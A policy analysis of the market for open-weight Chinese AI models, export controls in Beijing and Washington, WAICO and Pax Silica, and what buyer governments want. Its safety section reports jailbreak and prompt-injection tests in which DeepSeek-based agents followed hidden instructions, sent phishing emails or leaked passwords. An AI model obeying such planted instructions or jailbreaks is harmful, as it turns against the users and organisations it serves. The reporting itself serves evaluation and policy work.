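| Who could see the data | The cloud company; US authorities with a legal order | Alibaba; Chinese authorities | The developer and its cloud supplier; US authorities with a legal order |
| Who could cut off service | The cloud company or Washington | Alibaba or Beijing | The developer, its cloud supplier or Washington |
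| Cost of changing model | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

In the first arrangement, Alibaba earns no money, sees no data and cannot shut the model off. It can stop publishing new versions, but the ministry keeps the one it has. American companies keep nearly all the money and leverage, although the model is Chinese. The program still bars Chinese models from its packages, so no consortium could offer this arrangement with federal help.

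Buyers in this part of the market mix layers from the American and Chinese stacks, so it is poorly described as a contest of whole stacks. A free Chinese model can raise demand for American chips and cloud services. That may help explain why Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, published an open letter defending open weights in July 2026.

Lock-in is also weaker for models than for clouds. To replace Qwen, the ministry would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and redo any fine-tuning (extra training on its own examples). It would keep the examples, the applications and the servers. The switch might take weeks for a simple question-answering system and months for a model deeply adapted to a local language. Governments do make such changes. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian model Sea-Lion on Meta's Llama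 and Google's Gemma, then released one built on Qwen in November 2025. Developers around the world moved from Llama to Qwen at about the same time, and they could later move to another model.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, disagrees. She compares free Chinese models to Huawei's telecom strategy, in which a cheap component attracts customers who then come to depend on the rest of the stack. This is plausible where the customer has no engineers. A town that buys a box with Qwen, Ascend chips and a maintenance contract depends on its supplier for nearly everything. But customers can still use the free models without the Chinese stack, and for now Huawei's chip shortage limits how many can buy it. Sharma's argument will be much stronger if Huawei gets past the shortage, because open weights also give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimize their hardware for (Cheung and Wang, 2026,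 *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

### Are the models safe to use?

American warnings about Chinese AI often conflate three problems that need different remedies: where the data goes, what the weights contain, and how well the model resists misuse.

The data problem comes from DeepSeek's hosted service, whose app stores conversations on servers in China. Italy ordered the app blocked in January 2025, and South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without consent. The same model running on the ministry's rented servers sends nothing to DeepSeek unless someone connects it to a Chinese service.

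Chinese open-weight models can remain censored after users download them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* notes that developers build some political restrictions into the weights before release. For its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI downloaded three DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so the results describe the weights and not the app. The DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic, which is fairly reassuring for a Brazilian or Egyptian ministry. Censorship is a greater concern for a school system that wants a history tutor than for a tax office.

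Political training may also make a model's code less secure. The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time under neutral instructions, and 27 percent of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental by-product of training than deliberate sabotage. The finding concerns one old model, but a buyer can only catch such a flaw by testing for it.

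DeepSeek did much worse on CAISI's misuse tests. With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by hiding hostile instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those built on American frontier models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or leaked passwords.

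CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the exports program. But its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide for framing to explain. The age of the results is a bigger weakness, because DeepSeek has since replaced all the models CAISI tested.

The two misuse findings also have different consequences for a buyer. Agent hijacking directly endangers the ministry that deploys the agents, though the ministry can filter inputs and limit what the agents may do. Jailbreaking mostly endangers other people, and better safeguards in the published weights would only partly reduce that danger. As Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* explains, anyone can fine-tune open weights, including American ones, for almost any purpose. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM 5.3 could turn security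 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Countries are exposed to such attacks whether or not they use GLM themselves.

### Beijing's draft export controls

The supply of free Chinese models depends on Beijing's consent. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026). The strictest option discussed was barring public release.

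On October 16, China's Commerce and Science ministries published a draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft exempts technology that is already open-source or in published papers, and puts the technical definitions in an annex. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions cover models above 2 trillion parameters and that future open-source releases will qualify for automatic licenses. Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by an account affiliated with Chinese state television, lists two further criteria: more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and performance in the global top ten. It does not explain whether a model must meet one criterion or all of them.

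According to the same article, the draft would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", regardless of the model's size.

How a foreign customer gets the model matters as much as which model it is. The ministry's spokesperson set out the distinctions to Xinhua:

- Access through an API, an app or a website is outside the controls, even if the model itself is restricted. So are lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device.
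- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad needs a license.
- If those servers belong to the Chinese company's own overseas cloud, the license can be automatic.
- Open-source releases also get automatic licenses, which the ministry promises to issue almost on filing.

The draft rules would affect a government that wanted to run one of Alibaba's largest unpublished models in its own data center, but not the ministry that downloaded Qwen. Alibaba would have to apply for a full license to supply the model that way, but could get an automatic license to offer it through its own cloud. The draft therefore steers such customers toward Chinese-run clouds. Washington's November chip rule similarly favors American clouds in Indonesia and Brazil.

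Public comments closed on November 15. In the meantime, exporters must register each transfer of the listed technologies, stating the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also reports that by October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

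CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. Open releases could continue under automatic licenses, but Beijing could stop issuing them. It also has reasons to keep issuing them. Cheung and Wang argue that open release helps China make up for its shortage of computing power, and they expect a tiered system with free basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones. Buyers could then keep the models they had but might wait longer for new versions. Even before the draft, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised companies to keep a backup for any Chinese model they rely on.

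### What Washington can do

American officials have considered restrictions of their own. In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3's release, reports suggested that some wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which other companies also signed, opposed such restrictions, and OpenAI added its name within days. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, said that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

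A domestic ban would also fail to serve the program's purpose, because it would not remove Qwen from servers abroad. Washington could press other governments to adopt similar bans, as it did with Huawei's 5G equipment, but downloaded model files are far harder to find than radio masts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so export controls have to apply at an earlier stage. The obvious place to apply them is the supply of chips.

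Another possible chokepoint is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Some critics accuse Moonshot of building Kimi from stolen American material. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the companies behind the July letter rejected this charge and asked for targeted legal remedies against actual misappropriation, because every major lab uses distillation. Stricter checks on who uses American models might slow Chinese developers somewhat, but models already published could not be recalled.

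The United States could instead offer better open-weight models of its own. The White House's AI Action Plan endorsed American open-weight models in July 2025, and a month later the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science at the Allen Institute for AI. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that policies that hold back such models are the greatest single threat to the American lead. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

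The commercial problem with this approach is that an open model as good as Anthropic's or OpenAI's best would undercut the sales that pay for their research, so American companies have reason to keep their open models weaker than their closed ones. Chinese developers have less foreign revenue to lose. The safety objection is also serious, since a stronger American open model would be as easy to misuse as GLM 5.3. But most governments do not need the strongest model. For them, a small American model that is somewhat safer than Qwen and good in Portuguese or Indonesian would probably do more than a ban. Switching models is easy, so it would not be too late to offer one.

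## What buyer governments want and what China's diplomacy offers

A government that buys AI from abroad also accepts terms on matters such as who can see its data and who can switch the system off. In its diplomacy, China promises developing countries more say over those terms. The United States makes its own promises, but an export order it issued in June 2026 damaged their credibility by taking two of the best American models offline for almost three weeks.

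### China's Action Plan

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) appeared on July 26, 2025, three days after Trump's executive order. It has 13 points, several of which bear directly on foreign buyers:

- On infrastructure, it calls for faster construction of power supplies, networks and data centers, and for a "unified computing power standard system". It also wants to help the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".
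- On open source, it supports cross-border developer communities and open sharing of technical documentation.
- On capacity building, it encourages leading AI countries to run training programs, set up joint laboratories and hold matchmaking events for suppliers and buyers.
- On standards, it backs dialogue through existing international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, with a strong role for industry.
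- On governance, it treats the United Nations as the "main channel" and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The plan contains no binding commitments. It uses phrases like "we need to" and "we encourage", and gives no sums, deadlines or division of labor. The open-source passage promises an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves room for restrictions. With its draft export controls of October 2026, Beijing is in effect trying to decide which models are sensitive.

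On July 17, 2026, China's main planning agency and other departments issued a follow-up plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang also proposed an international AI organization in July 2025, but the proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November, a ministry spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38.

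SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa. The list omits India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and every EU country. It also omits Egypt, where Huawei has made its most concrete offer of Ascend chips, so membership is a poor guide to who will buy Chinese hardware.

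The organization, known as WAICO, has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are to train people and widen access to AI, to match suppliers with buyers, and to support the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's main functions. This could become its most important power, because if members wrote shared standards into their tenders, the companies that had helped draft those standards would have an advantage in bidding. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, considers it an open question whether, in practice, WAICO will be pluralist or will spread Chinese-led standards.

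WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify, and its Foreign Ministry said three days later that it was still working to get the organization running. The projects President Xi Jinping announced at the launch are China's own. Caixin Global (2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centers with regional blocs such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training pledge averages 1,000 places a year, or fewer than 30 for each of the other WAICO members even if they received all of them.

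Beijing presents its AI diplomacy as a matter of fairness. Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). American analysts tend to see a sales strategy. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official now at a congressional commission on China, warned a few weeks before the launch of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries rely on cheap Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) that Beijing is courting these countries to get their help in setting global norms, and that the popularity of Chinese models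 makes this possible.

These accounts are compatible. At the launch, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and a Chinese company that provided it would gain a customer. The American program works in much the same way. For now, CEIAS, a Central European think tank, judges China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful". That seems right, since only one member is known to have ratified the organization.

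### Pax Silica and the American idea of sovereignty

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to build a group of countries around a shared supply chain for chips and AI. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes its declaration as a pledge to coordinate on investment security, infrastructure and enforcement, in fields from minerals to frontier models. Like the executive order, the declaration does not name China. Signatories will "endeavor to provide access" to the full stack for trusted partners, a commitment about as weak as Beijing's "we encourage". In June 2026, 35 countries signed a further declaration, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

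Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who announced the signatures, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". The administration has also tried to redefine the term, arguing that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology" (quoted in CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, 2026).

The definition has some merit, because a country that insists on building everything at home will probably pay more for weaker systems. But it fits some American products much better than others. A ministry owns the Nvidia chips it buys, but not the cloud services or closed models it subscribes to, which are the products American companies are best at selling abroad. The November chip rule pushes buyers in Brazil and Indonesia further toward renting.

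### What buyers ask for

Pablo Chavez, a CNAS fellow who used to work on policy at Google and Microsoft, counted about 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in some 30 countries in 2024. By January 2026 he had counted nearly 130, in more than 50 countries. The governments behind them do not agree on what sovereignty means. Britain's AI minister has spoken of "strategic leverage", while delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defined sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, a standard that hardly any of those countries could meet.

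Buyer governments' practical requests are more modest. Several companies told the Commerce Department what the program should address, and Chavez thinks their lists reflect what foreign customers tell them. According to those lists, customers want control over data, computing, models and deployment, and assurances about US government access and what happens if Washington withdraws the service. CNAS adds that governments want work for local firms and that price can be decisive in poorer markets.

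CNAS proposes that the program answer with four commitments: security, resilience, openness and partnership.

CNAS recommends confidential computing for security. A cloud provider normally encrypts data in storage and in transit but must decrypt it in memory to process it, and could in principle read it then. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the memory encrypted as well, and the customer releases the key only after the chip proves cryptographically that it is running the approved software. At least two American providers offer this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud computing, and CNAS would use program financing to cover part of the difference for sensitive work such as health and defense.

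Encrypting data with a key the provider doesn't hold addresses much of the worry about data. The CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored, but a provider without the key can hand over little that anyone can read. Chavez points out that encryption leaves this legal power in place. Encryption also doesn't stop Washington from ordering the provider to end the service.

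CNAS argues that keeping all data inside one country can make it less safe. A fire at a French data center in Strasbourg in 2021 destroyed the data of thousands of customers. More recently, Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centers in the UAE, causing severe outages in banking and payments, and Emirati data-residency rules limited the use of backups abroad. CNAS concludes that sovereignty should mean "continuity under crisis" and that American clouds provide it well. They do in the case of fires and missiles, but a backup in another of the same company's data centers is no help in a dispute with Washington.

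CNAS wants the program to offer American open-weight models, after safety testing, to governments that will accept somewhat weaker performance in return for control. A government that runs such a model on its own machines can keep using it regardless of what the US government later decides.

The last commitment, partnership, means giving local companies a real role. CNAS's example is Honduras, which launched a "sovereign AI platform" in November 2025. MeetKai, a Californian company, supplied the infrastructure through Hondutel, the state telephone company, which gave it regulatory standing and government contacts it could not have built alone. The case shows how an American company can enter a small market, though the launch does not show that Hondurans use the platform. It also shows how loosely the word "sovereign" is now used, since Honduras invoked "technological independence" for an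 American-supplied system.

Chavez sees the same problem in Washington's whole offer. He says the partner country decides how a system is configured and what rules govern its use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control, even when local companies build and operate the data centers. The administration has not guaranteed uninterrupted access, or the right to move elsewhere if American policy changes. It also has not said whether a "sovereign" system may include a Chinese model. Chavez thinks it should state clearly when it may suspend service and give partners a practical way to leave. He concedes that some gap in control is unavoidable, because the United States makes most of the technology.

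His argument is strongest for cloud services and closed models. Chips that a country already owns keep working after a political dispute, although the country may be unable to get more.

### The June 2026 export controls

Chavez published his warning about continuity in February 2026. Four months later, while companies were still applying to the program, Washington provided an example.

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model widely in the second week of June. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had restricted to a small group of users because of its hacking abilities. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it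 gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered close allies and even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department used a new legal basis, treating access to a hosted model as an export. In three earlier opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely in a cloud was not an export. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios noted in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

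On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos. Anthropic said it could supply the model to a set of American organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but Fable remained unavailable. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear exactly why officials had changed their minds.

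Partners reacted within days. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Tom's Hardware. At the G7 summit on June 17, France's President Emmanuel Macron looked for a way to restore access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that Washington had for the first time effectively used the "kill switch" Europeans had feared.

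In some ways the episode was milder than that. It lasted 19 days and involved two models so new that few essential services could have depended on them. American customers also lost access. Mayer Brown thinks the government had a factual basis for its security concern, and any country that hosted a model with such abilities might have intervened.

For a buyer, the way Washington acted is more worrying than the length of the outage. It gave no notice, published no rule, made no exception for allies, and used a power that its own published opinions suggested it did not have. A finance ministry cannot plan for action like that. Before June, CNAS wrote that fears of a kill switch might be "overblown". Since then, any careful government that uses a top American model over the internet needs a backup, and the cheapest is often an open-weight model from China. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the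 commerce secretary, expected much of the world to move toward Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

Chinese suppliers are no more independent of their government than American ones are of theirs. Beijing has already held back imports of American chips that its own companies wanted to buy, and the draft controls would let it decide who may install the largest unpublished Chinese models abroad. It could also order Alibaba to cut off a foreign customer. China's advantage is that many of its best models are open-weight, so neither government can recall them. An American open-weight model offers the same protection, so the June episode strengthens CNAS's case for openness more than the case for buying Chinese.

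### What governments have done

Declarations cost little, so purchases and procurement rules are better evidence of what governments want.

The European Union is making sovereignty a requirement in its purchasing. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework includes an objective to minimize dependence on technology from outside the EU. Chavez had described the framework by February, so the June controls cannot have caused it. He also suspects that some European requirements are disguised trade barriers. A week after the order, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies now partner with European companies. But Europe lacks large data centers and the electricity to run them, and its AI companies have fallen behind. According to The Decoder, some European researchers want heavy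 joint investment, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Europe will probably keep buying American AI for most purposes while moving its most sensitive work to European suppliers.

The UAE has tied itself more closely to the United States. It hosts Amazon data centers, and its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, traveled to Washington for the Pax Silica event. Sharaf described the country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" and said it was too early to tell what the Anthropic order would mean. The UAE does not appear among WAICO's members.

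India, also absent from WAICO, has gone further in building its own layers of the stack. The government's IndiaAI Mission runs a national data platform, subsidizes computing power and pays for models in Indian languages. American chips remain central to these efforts, and the big American cloud companies are expanding in the country. The government is trying to control who gets computing power and on what terms, which it can do without making the chips. Chavez thinks the exports program would add little in India, because the deals are happening without it, and might slow them down.

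Several swing markets deal with both sides. Brazil is a founding member of WAICO, and American cloud providers offer confidential computing there, while Rio de Janeiro's city government has built on Qwen. Kenya joined WAICO after backing the data center that Microsoft and G42 had planned there. Malaysia also joined while considering Huawei chips for its national AI project. Singapore did not join, but its Sea-Lion model has moved from American base models to Qwen.

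These examples count against the idea that a country must choose a side, an idea that seems to underlie Washington's warnings to Malaysia and its exclusion of Chinese models from the program. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because Rio and Singapore adopted free models, Malaysia had not chosen a supplier by September, and joining WAICO does not oblige a country to buy anything from China. So far, governments have shown that they will accept Chinese software and diplomacy alongside American technology, but few have had to decide whether to pay for Chinese AI hardware as well.

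Washington has already made some close allies choose sides over Huawei's 5G equipment, and it could press them to keep Ascend chips out of government data centers. But the French and German agencies were not turning to Huawei or Alibaba. In Europe, the American program's main rival for sensitive contracts is likely to be a European company, and a promise to protect customers from China gives them little reason to choose Microsoft over that company.
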